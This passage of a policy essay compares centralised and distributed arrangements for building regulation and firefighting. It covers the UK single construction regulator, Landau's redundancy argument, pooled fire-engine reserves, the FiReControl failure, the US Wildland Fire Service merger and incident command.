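The inquiry's first recommendation was a single regulator for the construction industry. Gowling WLG, a law firm, describes it as an independent body headed by a Construction Regulator who would report to the Secretary of State. According to the firm, evidence to the inquiry had suggested that no existing regulator had a "big picture view" of the building system, so nobody connected separate warnings.

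Parliament had already set up the Building Safety Regulator through the Building Safety Act 2022. The regulator is now the building control authority for higher-risk buildings, which have at least two homes and are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high, so their builders can no longer choose a lenient inspector. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that other functions remained scattered after the Act. The inquiry wanted to bring them together. Mansbridge (2026), in *BSR To Be Brought Out Of HSE*, counts twelve such functions, including overseeing building control, regulating construction products, licensing contractors for higher-risk buildings and accrediting fire risk assessors.

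The case for a merger is that one body could combine information previously held in different places. A regulator that knew about the 2001 test and saw builders' plans could have noticed the same panels being used on towers. It would also have needed the will to act, which the central department lacked.

One practical objection is that a reorganisation could distract the existing regulator, which was taking too long to make decisions. Inside Housing's *Government presses on with plans for single construction regulator* reports that a House of Lords committee wanted to delay the new body until the Building Safety Regulator began meeting its legal deadlines. The regulator's chief inspector of buildings had told the committee that creating the body would cause "disruption". Performance has since improved. Construction Enquirer's *BSR turns the tide as approvals outpace new home applications*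 (2026) reports decisions on schemes covering nearly 15,000 homes in twelve weeks. The case for delay is therefore weaker than it was in late 2025, although a merger could still take experienced staff away from casework.

Central approval can also delay work that makes a building safer. Most building work on a higher-risk building cannot start until the regulator approves it. Emergency repairs are an exception, but replacing a broken alarm system, defective sprinklers or damaged fire doors may not count as a "repair", according to Mondaq's *Government moves to make higher-risk building safety requirements more proportionate*. Owners may have to pay people to patrol the building while they wait, and in extreme cases residents might have to move out. The government has proposed changes to the exception and has relaxed the procedure for some minor telecommunications work, such as drilling small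 holes for fibre optic cables.

A third objection is that the merged body might have to judge its own mistakes. If it advised ministers on guidance and also supervised the inspectors who applied that guidance, it would have reason to blame a bad result on the inspectors rather than on the guidance. Making the body independent of the ministry would protect it from some political pressure but would not remove this conflict.

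A dispute over a house in south London shows how several checks can fail the same owner. He extended the house and converted the loft, but his private inspector then became insolvent, so he asked Wandsworth Council for a certificate. Mondaq's *The Week That Was* (2026) reports that the council refused without adequately explaining why. The Building Safety Regulator rejected his appeal, partly on grounds the council had not used. In December 2025 a tribunal found that the regulator had acted unfairly and beyond its powers. The owner got a remedy because the tribunal was independent of both authorities, and a single regulator would also need an independent body to review its decisions.

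### Where the reform stood in late 2026

The UK government accepted the recommendation for a single regulator. Its *Progress report* (2025) announced a consultation document on 17 December 2025, and the public had until 20 March 2026 to respond. On 27 January 2026 the Building Safety Regulator left the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, and became a separate body under the housing ministry. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *BSR becomes standalone body in landmark step towards single construction regulator* (2026) presents the move as preparation for the merger into a single regulator.

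The move gave the regulator no new legal powers, according to Thomson Snell & Passmore's *Building Safety Act 2022* (2026). In late November 2026, construction products still had no single regulator, and the government had not decided whether the Building Safety Regulator would take on that work. An independent review of the whole building safety regime is due by April 2027.

The government went further on cladding in a Bill published on 14 October 2026. According to HCR Law's *The New Building Safety Bill* (2026), those responsible for residential buildings completed before 28 June 2022 that are over 11 metres or at least five storeys high would have to assess the external walls within a year of the Bill becoming law. Anyone who deliberately failed to make a building safe without a reasonable excuse could face up to two years in prison or a penalty of up to £500,000. If the responsible party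 did not act, the local authority or Homes England, the government's housing agency, could ask a tribunal for permission to do the work and recover the cost.

This step-in power is especially useful because a fine does not replace dangerous cladding. It also lets a local body and a central body go to the tribunal separately, so one can act if the other does not. Parliament may still amend the Bill, and either body would need the money and staff to carry out the work before it could recover the cost.

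### Landau's case for overlap

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau gave reasons to doubt the assumption behind the proposed merger, that scattered responsibility is a weakness. Reformers of public administration usually treated two offices doing the same work as waste. Landau pointed out that engineers deliberately duplicate important parts, such as a car's brakes, because any part can fail. He saw similar protection in American government, where courts, two legislative chambers and separate state governments can catch one another's errors. In an organisation with no overlap, one office's mistake may go uncorrected.

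His argument depends on the parts failing independently. Suppose that each of n inspectors misses a defect with probability p. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that they all miss it is pⁿ. Now suppose that with probability c they share one blind spot, so that either all of them see the defect or none does. The probability that all of them miss it becomes

cp + (1 − c)pⁿ.

The table uses the illustrative figure of a 30% chance that one inspector misses a defect.

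| Chance of a shared blind spot | One inspector | Two | Three | A very large number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 30% | 9.0% | 2.7% | Almost 0% |
| c = 0.25 | 30% | 14.3% | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| c = 0.5 | 30% | 19.5% | 16.4% | 15% |

With three inspectors, the chance of missing the defect is 2.7% if they are independent but about 16% if they share a blind spot half the time. In the second case, adding more inspectors can never bring the chance below 15%, because they would all make the same mistake. Two independent inspectors do better than that, at 9%. An authority adding another check should therefore look for one that uses different evidence, whether it is inspecting a wall or an AI model.

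Legal 500's *Unsafe Cladding Remediation* (2026) reports that, under the cladding Bill, Homes England would audit every external-wall assessment that recommended work, if a fire risk assessment had called for the wall to be assessed. It could also audit a proportion of those that found no work necessary. Dangerous walls that an assessor had missed would be in the second group, so it matters how many of these assessments Homes England audits and how it chooses them. The government expects to require all assessors to follow one published method, PAS 9980. If the auditors follow it too, they may catch careless work but miss a fault in the method itself. Fire-testing a few whole walls would be a more independent check.

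Extra inspections also help little if a later step fails. In the five-step example, a second independent inspector would raise the inspection step's success rate from 90% to 99%, but all five steps would still succeed only 65% of the time. A second body able to carry out all five steps separately would raise the chance that at least one body completed them all to 83%. Another visit to Yelland's mill would probably have produced another unfavourable opinion of its dug-out. The workers needed a second authority that could order the owner to replace it.

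### When each inspector relies on the others

Landau's critics can object that overlap may make people less careful. An inspector who knows that two others will check a building may spend less time on it, and so may the others. If three independent inspectors each missed 67% of defects instead of 30%, together they would do no better than one inspector who missed 30%. If they shared a blind spot half the time, they would lose their advantage once each missed about 49%.

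The Grenfell inquiry found that everyone involved in choosing materials for the outside wall thought someone else was responsible for the safety of the materials. The architect, the contractors and the council's surveyor all failed to check the wall fully, although they looked like several safeguards on an organisation chart.

In Victoria's protected forests, the two departments provided no working safeguard. Landau's argument applies only when each body has a duty to do the work and enough staff for it. The law can help by requiring each inspector to record a separate judgement before seeing the others' conclusions, and by holding each one responsible for a missed defect even if the others missed it too.

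The cladding Bill would require regulators to cooperate, which should make it less likely that a warning stays within one office. But regulators who share their opinions too early may talk one another into the same mistake. They could avoid much of this by sharing test results and defect reports immediately but withholding their conclusions until each has finished its own assessment.

### Inspectors who know the people they inspect

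Local inspection makes it easier for fire officers to keep in close contact with building officials, as Holroyd's committee argued. A fire officer who regularly talks to the building surveyor may hear about a blocked staircase while the building is still being planned. Correcting the plan is much cheaper than rebuilding the staircase, and a distant inspector might not see the plan in time.

But local contact can make an inspector reluctant to enforce the rules. Stretton wrote that some forest officers had become "too friendly with the millers" whose work they were supposed to check. Yet he also recommended keeping each officer in one district for as long as practicable, because local people would respect an officer who knew their country well. Both observations are plausible, but he did not explain how officers could stay for years without becoming even friendlier with the millers.

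Holroyd's argument is about contact between two kinds of official, while Stretton's complaint is about officials' contact with the businesses they inspect. These two kinds of contact are harder to separate when a council owns the building, as at Grenfell, where the council was both the surveyor's employer and the landlord. An outside inspector is most valuable for council-owned buildings.

Moving inspectors to a national employer would not necessarily distance them from the people they inspect. Victoria's forest officers already worked for a statewide body, but they met the millers in their own districts and depended on them for everyday cooperation. Rotating officers between districts would reduce the problem, but they would have less local knowledge. A better arrangement may be for local inspectors to visit and advise, then refer any serious defect not fixed by a set deadline to an official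 elsewhere, who decides whether to penalise the owner. But an inspector who wants to protect a friend can leave the defect out of his report, so the outside authority would also need to revisit some of the buildings he had passed.

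## Sharing crews, equipment and control rooms

Inspectors have to visit every building, so sixteen similar districts need about sixteen times as many inspectors as one. But a district needs spare fire engines only on its bad days, so districts whose bad days come at different times can share a smaller reserve than they would need separately.

### The arithmetic of a pooled reserve

Suppose that each of sixteen districts has enough engines for an average day and keeps 4 spare ones for bad days, 64 spares in all (the figures are illustrative). On most days some districts are busier than usual and others quieter, and the differences partly cancel out. The pooled reserve that gives the same cover is

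R = r√(n[1 + (n − 1)ρ]).

Here r is the reserve each district would keep on its own, n is the number of districts, and ρ is the correlation between demand in any two of them. When ρ is 0, their bad days are independent, and when it is 1, they always coincide. If demand in each district has a standard deviation of σ (a measure of how far it usually strays from its average), total demand has a standard deviation of σ√(n[1 + (n − 1)ρ]). The formula follows because the pooled reserve covers the same number of standard deviations as each separate reserve did.

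If the districts' bad days are independent, they need 4 × √16 = 16 spare engines in total, a quarter of the 64 they had. At a correlation of 0.5 they need 4 × √(16 × 8.5), or about 47, and at a correlation of 1 they still need all 64.

The table gives the number of spare engines per district for pools of different sizes.

| Correlation | 4 districts | 16 districts | 100 districts |
|---|---|---|---|
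| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

If bad days are independent across districts, a bigger pool always costs much less per district. With even a modest correlation, most of the savings come while the pool is still small. At a correlation of 0.2, going from sixteen districts to a hundred saves less than a fifth of an engine per district, which may not cover the cost of the extra administration.

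If 4 spare engines cover a district on a day when demand is two standard deviations above average, and demand follows a bell curve, that district runs short on about 2.3% of days. With sixteen separate and independent reserves, at least one district runs short on about 31% of days. A shared pool with "the same cover" runs short on only about 2.3% of days, but a shortage may then affect any of the sixteen districts. Real fire seasons produce more extreme days than a bell curve does, so a cautious fire service would treat 16 engines as the minimum for the pool.

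Distance reduces the saving, because an engine an hour away can't help in the first ten minutes. If engines can arrive in time only within their own group of four adjoining districts, each group needs its own reserve of 8, so the four groups need 32 engines instead of 16.

Neighbours also tend to share weather. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 within each group of four and 0 between groups. Separate group reserves would then need about 51 engines in total, while a single pool for all sixteen districts would need only about 25. The engines most likely to be free are therefore those farthest away. Distant help suits a forest fire, which may burn for days, much better than a house fire. It makes sense for districts to keep the engines they need at once close by and to pool those they may need later.

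### Mutual aid when several districts are busy

Mutual aid agreements achieve some of this saving without putting all the engines under one owner. Each brigade keeps its own reserve, and the agreement specifies who may ask for help, how much a neighbour will send and who pays.

In Britain, the Act of 1938 told fire authorities to arrange mutual assistance as far as practicable, and the Act of 1947 required them to join reinforcement schemes for fires beyond their own resources. The schemes also covered places that a neighbour's engines could reach more easily. The Home Office report by Holroyd's committee describes how some councils went further and let a neighbour provide all their fire protection. Kent protected Canterbury, and Leicestershire protected all of Rutland.

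Councils were much less willing to give up their brigades permanently. By 1970 only two groups of authorities in England and Wales had chosen to form a fully combined fire authority: Berkshire with Reading, and the two halves of Suffolk with Ipswich. Others ran a brigade through a joint committee, which any member could leave and which could not raise a local tax or borrow money. Holroyd's committee had some evidence that, for these reasons, joint committees worked less smoothly than combined authorities. The government had the power to force authorities to combine but had never used it, and it could not force an authority of more than 100,000 people to combine with a larger neighbour.

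The main weakness of mutual aid is that several neighbours may be counting on the same engine. For example, five towns might have 6 engines each, and each town might plan to fight a large fire with its own 6 and 2 from each of the other four, or 14 in all. Each plan is reasonable on its own, but together they require 70 engines, and the towns own only 30. The towns discover the shortage only when two or three of them have fires on the same day.

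A mutual aid agreement can leave councils with fewer engines to share, because a council that expects help has less reason to buy a spare. If all the councils reason this way, the common reserve shrinks while the written plans stay the same. The agreement should therefore specify how many engines each member must keep as well as how many it must lend.

New Zealand's draft Bill of 1946 would have created a national emergency organisation that could draw on local brigades. The centre could not have required more than a quarter of a brigade's members to serve outside their district, or taken equipment essential to the town's own protection.

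Even if each town lends only a quarter of its firefighters, a single town in trouble can get a lot of help. If sixteen towns have 12 firefighters each and one has a great fire, the other fifteen can send it 3 each, or 45 in total, nearly four times its own strength. If four towns are on fire, the remaining twelve can send 36 between them, or 9 to each. If eight are on fire, each gets only 3. The cap protects the lenders and probably made the scheme easier for councils to accept, but it doesn't reduce the fall in help as the emergency spreads.

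The word "essential" would also have caused arguments. Many New Zealand brigades were small, and a small town with one fire engine could fairly call it essential. In practice the scheme might have supplied plenty of firefighters but too few pumps.

A central authority faces the same shortage of engines when every district is busy, but it can decide which fire matters most and order a reluctant brigade to go. Under mutual aid, a chief may keep his engines at home, perhaps rightly, if he fears that the fire will reach his own town next.

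### What the National Fire Service improved

Britain fully pooled its fire brigades in 1941, when the government merged about 1,625 of them into the National Fire Service. According to the Home Office report, central control welded them into "a single operational machine". Training, duty systems, uniforms, equipment, pay, discipline and promotion all became standard. The government adjusted the boundaries of the fire areas as it gained experience, and England and Wales ended up with about 40 areas.

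It's fairly certain that these changes made it easier to move crews around the country. Crews that had trained on the same equipment could work together, and no borough could refuse to send them. It's much harder to say how many buildings or lives they saved. Holroyd's committee gave a judgement rather than a measurement, as did Ede when he credited central direction with limiting the damage at Plymouth and Southampton.

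Comparing fire losses before and after August 1941 would not show whether the new service worked better than the old brigades, because losses could have fallen under either system. The heaviest months of German bombing had ended that May, so the new service faced fewer major raids. The government was also spending far more on firefighting than councils had in peacetime, and wartime recruits had increased the number of firefighters.

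The postwar period provides better evidence. Parliament kept the wartime promise to return the service to local government, but to far fewer authorities than before. By the time Holroyd reported, England and Wales had 131 brigades and Scotland had 11. The smallest that the committee mentioned, Merionethshire's, had seven full-time and 73 part-time firefighters, while London's had 4,908 full-time firefighters. Some of the gain from nationalisation therefore came from having fewer, larger brigades, and Britain kept that part of the gain without a national service.

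Common standards also lasted with very little compulsion. Joint committees of officials, councils and firefighters drew up equipment specifications that left room for local variation, and brigades generally accepted the resulting recommendations. Ministers had the power to make general regulations on equipment design but never used it.

Central bulk buying did not last. The Act of 1947 let the Secretary of State buy equipment in bulk if fire authorities asked, but over the following decades they never did. Each placed its own orders, though some councils formed buying groups. Perhaps a national purchase would have saved little, or councils did not want central government choosing their fire engines.

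### Holroyd on the size of a brigade

Holroyd's committee wanted the brigades to stay local, but with fewer of them. It thought the best size for a brigade was about 30 stations, with 1,100 to 1,300 firefighters. It counted two part-time stations as one full-time station.

The committee opposed small brigades partly because the larger the area under one chief, the more he could plan cover and concentrate crews and engines without asking a neighbouring brigade. Where a county brigade surrounded a town that had its own, each needed an expensive control room, and the committee saw no reason for having two except the boundary.

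The rest of its case was about staffing. A small brigade, it said, had too few specialists, struggled to release anyone for a course, and soon ran out of posts for an ambitious officer to apply for. The reserve formula leaves out the gains from easing these problems, and those gains don't depend on whether bad days coincide.

The committee set the upper limit so that the chief officer could know his officers and firefighters and control operations himself. It thought that above a certain size he would become largely an administrator. In thinly populated country, even 30 stations could spread over too large an area for one person to supervise.

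Holroyd's committee applied its recommended brigade size flexibly. A separate royal commission had proposed 61 fire authorities for England, 38 of which would have had fifteen stations or fewer, half the recommended size. The committee wanted some of these to combine, leaving about 40 brigades in England, and wanted Wales to go from 14 to about five. But it accepted London's brigade of some 118 stations because the area was almost wholly urban and a single brigade had obvious operational advantages there. It also accepted, "with some reluctance", large brigades for the proposed metropolitan areas, as long as each was split into separate commands.

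That last condition weakens the case for an upper limit. If a brigade of 118 stations can work as several commands of a manageable size, the limit applies to each command rather than to the whole organisation. A national service could be divided in the same way, as the wartime service was.

A large organisation still has drawbacks, such as extra layers of management and slower decisions. The committee didn't measure these, and it didn't compare the costs or fire losses of brigades of different sizes. Its figure of 30 stations is the judgement of people who had visited 18 brigades, and is best read as a rough guide to how much one chief can supervise. The reserve formula also weakens the case for continued expansion, since most of the saving from pooling comes from the first few districts that join.

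### The Scottish and New Zealand mergers

Scotland merged its eight fire services into one in April 2013, while England kept local services. The new service runs roughly 350 stations, most with part-time or volunteer crews. Holroyd's committee counted two such stations as one full-time station. On that count, the new service has a little over 200 stations, about seven times the number the committee thought best. The old services averaged more than 25 on the same count, so a typical one already had most of the advantages the committee wanted.

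Audit Scotland, which audits the country's public bodies, reported in 2015 that the merger had not harmed the service to the public and was on course to save more than planned. In 2018 it warned that the service had a large backlog of spending on buildings, vehicles and equipment. The savings and the backlog may be related, because a service can meet its savings target for some years by putting off repairs, but a backlog can also predate a merger or result from a tight capital budget.

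Several things besides the merger could explain a difference between Scotland and England. Governments were cutting public spending in both countries, so English brigades cut staff too. The number of fires had been falling in both countries for years before 2013. Scotland also has many island and remote stations with part-time or volunteer crews, and its response times depend heavily on whether those crews can turn out on a weekday. The savings are an estimate, because nobody knows what eight separate services would have spent.

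A more convincing test would match Scottish districts with English ones that had similar populations and similar trends before 2013, then compare how quickly engines arrived and how many people died in fires. Even this test would not separate the effects of the merger from those of other changes in Scottish policy at the time.

New Zealand took longer to form a single service. Under the council that Parliament created in 1949, brigades in small or poor districts still often lacked modern equipment. In 1973 crews at Parnell in Auckland used a caustic agent to neutralise toxic chemicals, and the agent injured 41 firefighters. Poor equipment and coordination hindered the response. A 1975 Act created a national urban service. Rural firefighting stayed with local fire authorities, under national coordination, until July 2017, when a new body, Fire and Emergency New Zealand, took over both urban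 and rural firefighting.

The 2017 merger is hard to assess because the whole country changed on one day, leaving no separate districts to compare. Its effect on volunteers is especially uncertain. Volunteers might leave because they resent a distant employer, as Stretton feared in Victoria, but rural towns also lose them when young people move away or commuters can't leave work. A count of volunteers would be of little use without turnout figures and the reasons people gave for leaving. The strongest argument for the merger is the practical one that a fire on the edge of a town can spread beyond the urban brigade's area of responsibility.

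### FiReControl

Call-takers should be easier to pool than fire engines, because a phone call reaches a room 200 miles away as quickly as one next door. In the early 2000s England had 46 fire control rooms, which answered emergency calls and sent out the engines. They had about 350 people on duty at any one time, an average of fewer than eight per room. If the rooms' busy spells were independent of one another, merging the rooms in groups of five would cut the number of spare call-takers needed by more than half.

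FiReControl was a government plan to replace the 46 control rooms with nine regional centres on one national computer system. Each centre would be able to take over another's calls and send fire engines anywhere in the country. The government cancelled the project in December 2010, before any centre was in use. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, estimated in *The failure of the FiReControl project* (2011) that the project had wasted at least £469 million.

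The first warning came in 2000, before the project started, when the consultants Mott MacDonald told the government that nine control rooms would be the most efficient number but that it could not reach that number in the short to medium term. They recommended 21. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government wanted a service that could handle a national emergency, and an updated report in 2003 recommended regional rooms after all. Ministers announced the project that December.

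The department in charge began buying the buildings in April 2004 and the computer system in May, before it had finished the business case. Government reviewers that April were worried by the project's "extraordinarily fast pace" and thought it was at significant risk of failure. The department gave the buildings priority because it feared that suitable sites would run out. It signed the computer contract with the aerospace company EADS in March 2007. Builders finished the first two centres three months later, about eighteen months before anyone expected the equipment to be ready.

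The forecasts got steadily worse, as the National Audit Office figures show.

| Date of estimate | Cost to the department | Yearly savings for local services | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2004 | £120 million | £22 million | £86 million saved |
| June 2007 | £340 million | £23 million | £50 million extra cost |
| July 2008 | £380 million | £8 million | £211 million extra cost |
| May 2009 | £380 million | £6 million | £218 million extra cost |
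| December 2010 | £635 million | No estimate | No estimate |

The first and last costs are not quite comparable. The 2004 estimate used that year's prices and left out the cost of installing equipment and of local preparation. The final figure uses later prices and includes the cost of the buildings until the last lease ends in 2035. The increase is still very large, and by 2007 the department itself estimated that the project would cost more than it saved.

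No law or contract obliged the local fire services to use the centres once they were ready. The department needed their agreement and did little to win it. Of the 27 services that answered an audit survey, 22 were dissatisfied with how the department had consulted them before approving the project, and none was satisfied with what it had told them about how the new centres would operate. Many never understood how a regional room would make them more efficient, and the falling estimates of savings suggest that their doubts were justified.

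The computer system then had to suit every fire service. The department had assumed that EADS could combine existing parts. But each service had its own rules for what to send to which kind of call, and in 2009 the project still had 45 sets of rules to reconcile. A national system needs either one set of rules or software that can handle all of them. The services never agreed on common ways of working, and the department never obtained software that could handle all their rules.

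Poor management made this worse. Five officials in turn held overall responsibility for the project. The department spent £68.6 million on consultants and interim staff, over three-quarters of the cost of its national team. Until late 2008, it had no system for judging the consultants' work. The contract had no interim milestones, so the department couldn't easily hold EADS to account for slow progress. The department also paid EADS only when the system had passed a major test, which left the company short of cash as the delays grew.

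By late 2010, finishing the project would have cost another £390 million, with no certainty that it would work. Cancelling it and improving the local control rooms would cost between £310 million and £400 million. The auditors thought cancellation was justified. The department still had nine purpose-built centres, eight of them without a tenant. Their upkeep had cost £32 million by March 2011.

The National Audit Office concluded that the root cause of the failure was an attempt to impose a national system on unwilling local bodies without enough legal power. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, made the same criticism in UK Parliament's *Fire Control* and called the scheme one of the worst project failures it had seen in many years.

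This diagnosis is persuasive but incomplete. With full legal power, the department could have made the fire services move in, but the buildings would still have had no working computer system. That power would have helped most at the start, when the department could have imposed a single set of rules before ordering the software. It could also have reached the same result more slowly by getting the fire services to agree, but it went ahead without compelling them or getting their consent.

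The case against FiReControl is also weaker when applied to sharing control rooms in general. After the cancellation, the local rooms still varied in what they could do and how well they could work together. They could have agreed on a common format for passing each other calls and engine locations, just as towns with different hydrants needed only a common hose thread. Each room could then have kept its own equipment and gained much of the benefit of sharing. The department moved towards this in 2011, when it proposed locally chosen collaboration with some government money, and most of those it consulted supported the idea.

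Even a successful FiReControl would have carried two risks. The first was correlated demand. The Fire Brigades Union doubted that about 30% fewer control staff could cope when large numbers of calls came in from everywhere at once. The second was common-cause failure, because all nine centres would have used one computer system. They could have covered for one another after a fire or a power cut at one site, but perhaps not after a fault in their shared software.

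### Federal wildland firefighting in the United States

American federal firefighters have long worked for several agencies. The Forest Service, in the Department of Agriculture, has the largest force. The others belonged to four Interior Department bureaus, which look after national parks, wildlife refuges, other public land and land held for Native American tribes.

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the Departments of the Interior and Agriculture to combine their wildfire programmes. The Department of the Interior (2025) asked Congress for $6.55 billion for a single US Wildland Fire Service, which would command all federal crews and control their funding. Federal News Network's *Trump tells Forest Service, Interior to merge wildfire management programs* (2025) reports that the administration promised lower costs and better coordination in its budget request, and that the main firefighters'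 union supported the plan.

Sharing crews is a weak argument for this merger, because the agencies already do it. A national coordination centre in Boise, Idaho, sends federal crews and aircraft to wherever fires are worst, regardless of which agency employs them. Supporters have a better case on problems that coordination does not solve. Hindustan Times' *Trump official warns US wildfire overhaul could lead to deaths, wrong decisions* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report, mentions problems with pay, administrative delays and staff retention. A single employer could deal with these in one place, though Congress could also raise pay without merging the agencies.

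Critics worry about separating firefighters from the people who manage the land. Thinning a forest or burning undergrowth in spring can matter as much as fighting fires in August. If one department manages the trees and another fights the fires, each can blame the other for a bad season, as Victoria's two departments did over grass and timber in 1939. The administration's answer is to give fire officials more say over planned burns. That might speed up the burns, but it would also create a new division of responsibility between fire officials and land managers, who must also consider wildlife, grazing and timber.

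In the summer of 2025 the House of Representatives wanted a study before going any further with the plan for a unified wildfire service. Bill Avey, a former national fire director of the Forest Service, told Mountain Journal that the plan was "a solution looking for a problem" (*Unified Wildfire Service Plan Stalls After Congress Demands Answers*).

In January 2026 the administration carried out the part of the plan it could do alone, moving firefighters from the Interior Department's own bureaus into the new service. Government Executive (2026) reported that no date had been announced for adding the Forest Service. Congress provided none of the money requested for the new agency, according to Colorado Public Radio's *The US Wildland Fire Service has officially launched* (2026). Inside Climate News' *Congress Has Doubts About the Trump Administration's New Wildfire Management Plans* reports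 that the spending bill included language declining to endorse the consolidation.

The new service merges only the smaller forces, those of the Interior bureaus. The Forest Service accounts for 70% of federal firefighting costs, according to Resources' *Agencies Need to Manage Both Fire Prevention and Response*, and it is not part of the new service. The much larger division, between the Interior and Agriculture departments, remains.

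The Department of the Interior (2026) repeated the administration's request in its 2027 budget and said that the legal wording to set up the full service was still being prepared. In May 2026 a House subcommittee approved a spending bill that again left the two programmes separate (Taxpayers for Common Sense, 2026, *House Appropriations Subcommittee Passes Wildfire Funding Bill*). The Forest Service, meanwhile, has put its fire response, aircraft and fire spending under a single deputy chief, though field operations are unchanged (Roebuck, 2026, *U.S. Forest Service consolidates fire, aviation authority under one deputy chief*).

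The Forest Service is paying the Research Triangle Institute $1.16 million for the study Congress wanted on the risks and trade-offs of consolidation, according to *Forest Service advances probe of Trump wildfire plan* (Heller, 2026). The target date is 15 February 2027, and lawmakers have made clear that they won't let the plan advance without the study. FiReControl's managers began buying before they had a finished business case, and Congress has so far prevented the same mistake here.

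Michael Boren, the under secretary who oversees the Forest Service, told a private meeting on 4 November 2026 that the Interior Secretary wanted the reorganisation finished within five months and the President wanted it sooner. He expected some decisions to be wrong and said some of those "will lead to catastrophe", including deaths. He later said he had been talking about learning from losses. By then 21 people had died in wildland firefighting operations that year. The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon's Staggering Secret Admission About Deaths Exposed* (2026) reports that there is no known evidence that the restructuring caused those deaths, and that it is unclear which parts of the plan the deadline covers.

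A court order and a change of leadership have added to the uncertainty. In October a federal judge halted the Department of Agriculture's spending on a wider reorganisation of the Forest Service, which includes moving its headquarters and closing research sites. The government has appealed. Utah Public Radio's *Amid reorganization, the U.S. Forest Service has a new chief* (2026) reports that the chief who began the reorganisation stepped down on 3 December and was replaced by Jacqueline Buchanan, who has worked at the agency for three decades. Five months from Boren's speech would be early April 2027. That would leave Congress about seven weeks after the study's target date to read it, pass a law and let two departments merge their crews before the summer fires.

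## Command during a large fire

When crews arrive from several districts, someone has to give them a common plan and decide how much to leave to their judgement. The person with the widest view of a large fire is usually far away, while the crews close enough to feel the heat change may know nothing about conditions in the next valley.

### Perrow's dilemma

The sociologist Charles Perrow described this problem in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He classified industrial systems by their coupling and complexity.

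In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly affects the others, and there is little time or spare capacity to stop it. Suppose four crews are drawing water from one main. If a fifth crew opens its hose, the pressure drops for the other four within seconds. No crew knows how much water the others need, so one officer has to divide it among them.

In a complex system, small events can combine in ways that nobody planned for. Suppose a crew breaks a window at the back of a house to let out smoke. The fresh air feeds the fire, which rushes up the stairs towards a second crew. The second crew will notice the danger first, and should not have to wait for permission to leave.

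*Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's encyclopedia entry on his theory, explains that tightly coupled systems require central decisions because events move quickly and only the people at the top can see the whole system. Complex systems require decisions lower down, because only the people close to the work can make sense of an unexpected combination of small failures. The house fire is both tightly coupled and complex. An officer outside can see both crews but can't feel the heat on the stairs, and the crew on the stairs doesn't know about the window.

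Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for a system to be centralised and decentralised at once. He found that risky systems usually leaned too far towards central control, because designers and managers preferred it. His main remedy was to redesign such systems so that failures spread less easily, or to abandon the most dangerous ones. A fire service can't redesign a fire, but it can loosen the coupling by adding a second water supply, a firebreak or a reserve crew, each of which gives the commander more time to hear from the people at the front.

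### Moving authority to the person who knows

A group of researchers at Berkeley was more hopeful. Roberts writes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began in the mid-1980s to study what they called high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with few serious accidents. The group's best-known example was the American aircraft carrier. Orders on a carrier normally follow rank, but during flying operations even a junior sailor who sees something wrong on the deck can stop a landing. Authority moves to the person with the relevant knowledge and returns to the senior officers afterwards.

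A carrier uses central and local control at different moments, which is a good answer to the claim that an organisation can't combine them. It is less clear whether other organisations can copy this. Perrow cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who compared the two theories using accidents and near-misses in the American nuclear defence system. Sagan found the high-reliability theory inadequate, partly because the organisations' own interests kept them from learning from accidents. Authority can also move to the expert only if the others know who the expert is. A carrier's crew lives and trains together for months, whereas the people managing a bushfire response may have met that morning.

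In an experiment by Driskell and Salas, people of both high and low status became more receptive to their partners' views under stress. This contrasts with the common expectation that authority moves upwards in a crisis, which they describe as one of the most frequently cited propositions in research on organisations. Small groups doing a laboratory task differ greatly from a government in an emergency, but the result gives reason to doubt that stress always makes leaders stop listening.

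In a 1993 article reprinted in Boin's *Crisis Management*, Paul 't Hart, Uriel Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin reviewed the evidence from governments and argued that centralisation is only one of several ways they respond to a crisis. Lower-level officials sometimes act on their own because they can't wait, and leaders sometimes avoid deciding at all. A plan that relies on headquarters to take charge therefore needs to allow for headquarters not doing so.

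### The Incident Command System

In the autumn of 1970, fires in California killed 16 people and burned more than half a million acres in 13 days. Agencies that came to help one another used different words for the same equipment, had incompatible radios and often worked from separate plans. Over the next few years, federal, state and local fire agencies developed the Incident Command System to deal with these problems. In *The Incident Command System*, Nash cites the US emergency agency's description of the system as a framework that gives different organisations a common hierarchy.

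At a growing fire, the system works roughly as follows:

1. The senior officer on the first engine takes command and keeps it until a named person formally takes over.
2. As more crews arrive, the commander divides them into groups. Each leader supervises between three and seven people or units, and ideally about five.
3. When the work becomes too much for one person, the commander appoints chiefs for operations, planning, logistics and finance. The commander keeps any job that nobody else has taken on.
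4. The commander sets written objectives for a fixed period, such as keeping the fire west of a road until nightfall. Group leaders decide how to achieve them.
5. As the fire dies down, the commander closes the sections that are no longer necessary.

Everyone uses the same job titles and plain words for equipment, so a crew from another state can join a group without learning new terms. If several agencies have legal responsibility for the fire, they can form a unified command. Their commanders agree on objectives and a single plan, and one operations chief gives the orders.

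Giving each leader fewer subordinates leaves more time for each one, but reports take longer to reach the commander. Suppose a commander has 625 firefighters and every leader has five subordinates. A firefighter's report then passes through four steps to reach the commander. If each step takes three minutes, the report and the reply take 24 minutes, during which a fire moving at 10 kilometres an hour travels 4 kilometres. With 25 subordinates per leader, there are only two steps, so the exchange could take 12 minutes. But a leader who needs two minutes with each subordinate would then take 50 minutes to speak to all of them, instead of ten. A large fire therefore needs many leaders, and most of them must be able to act without asking the commander.

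In 2001 Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts published a study of how a large fire department used the system. They found that its reliability depended on how officers adapted the formal structure as well as on the structure itself. Officers added to the structure as a fire grew, moved people between jobs, and let those with the right expertise take authority whatever their rank. If the first plan failed, the commander could pull everyone back and start a new one. Crews could also improvise within limits. The study shows convincingly that a formal hierarchy can be flexible, but it examined only one experienced department, so it can't separate the effect of the system from that of the people.

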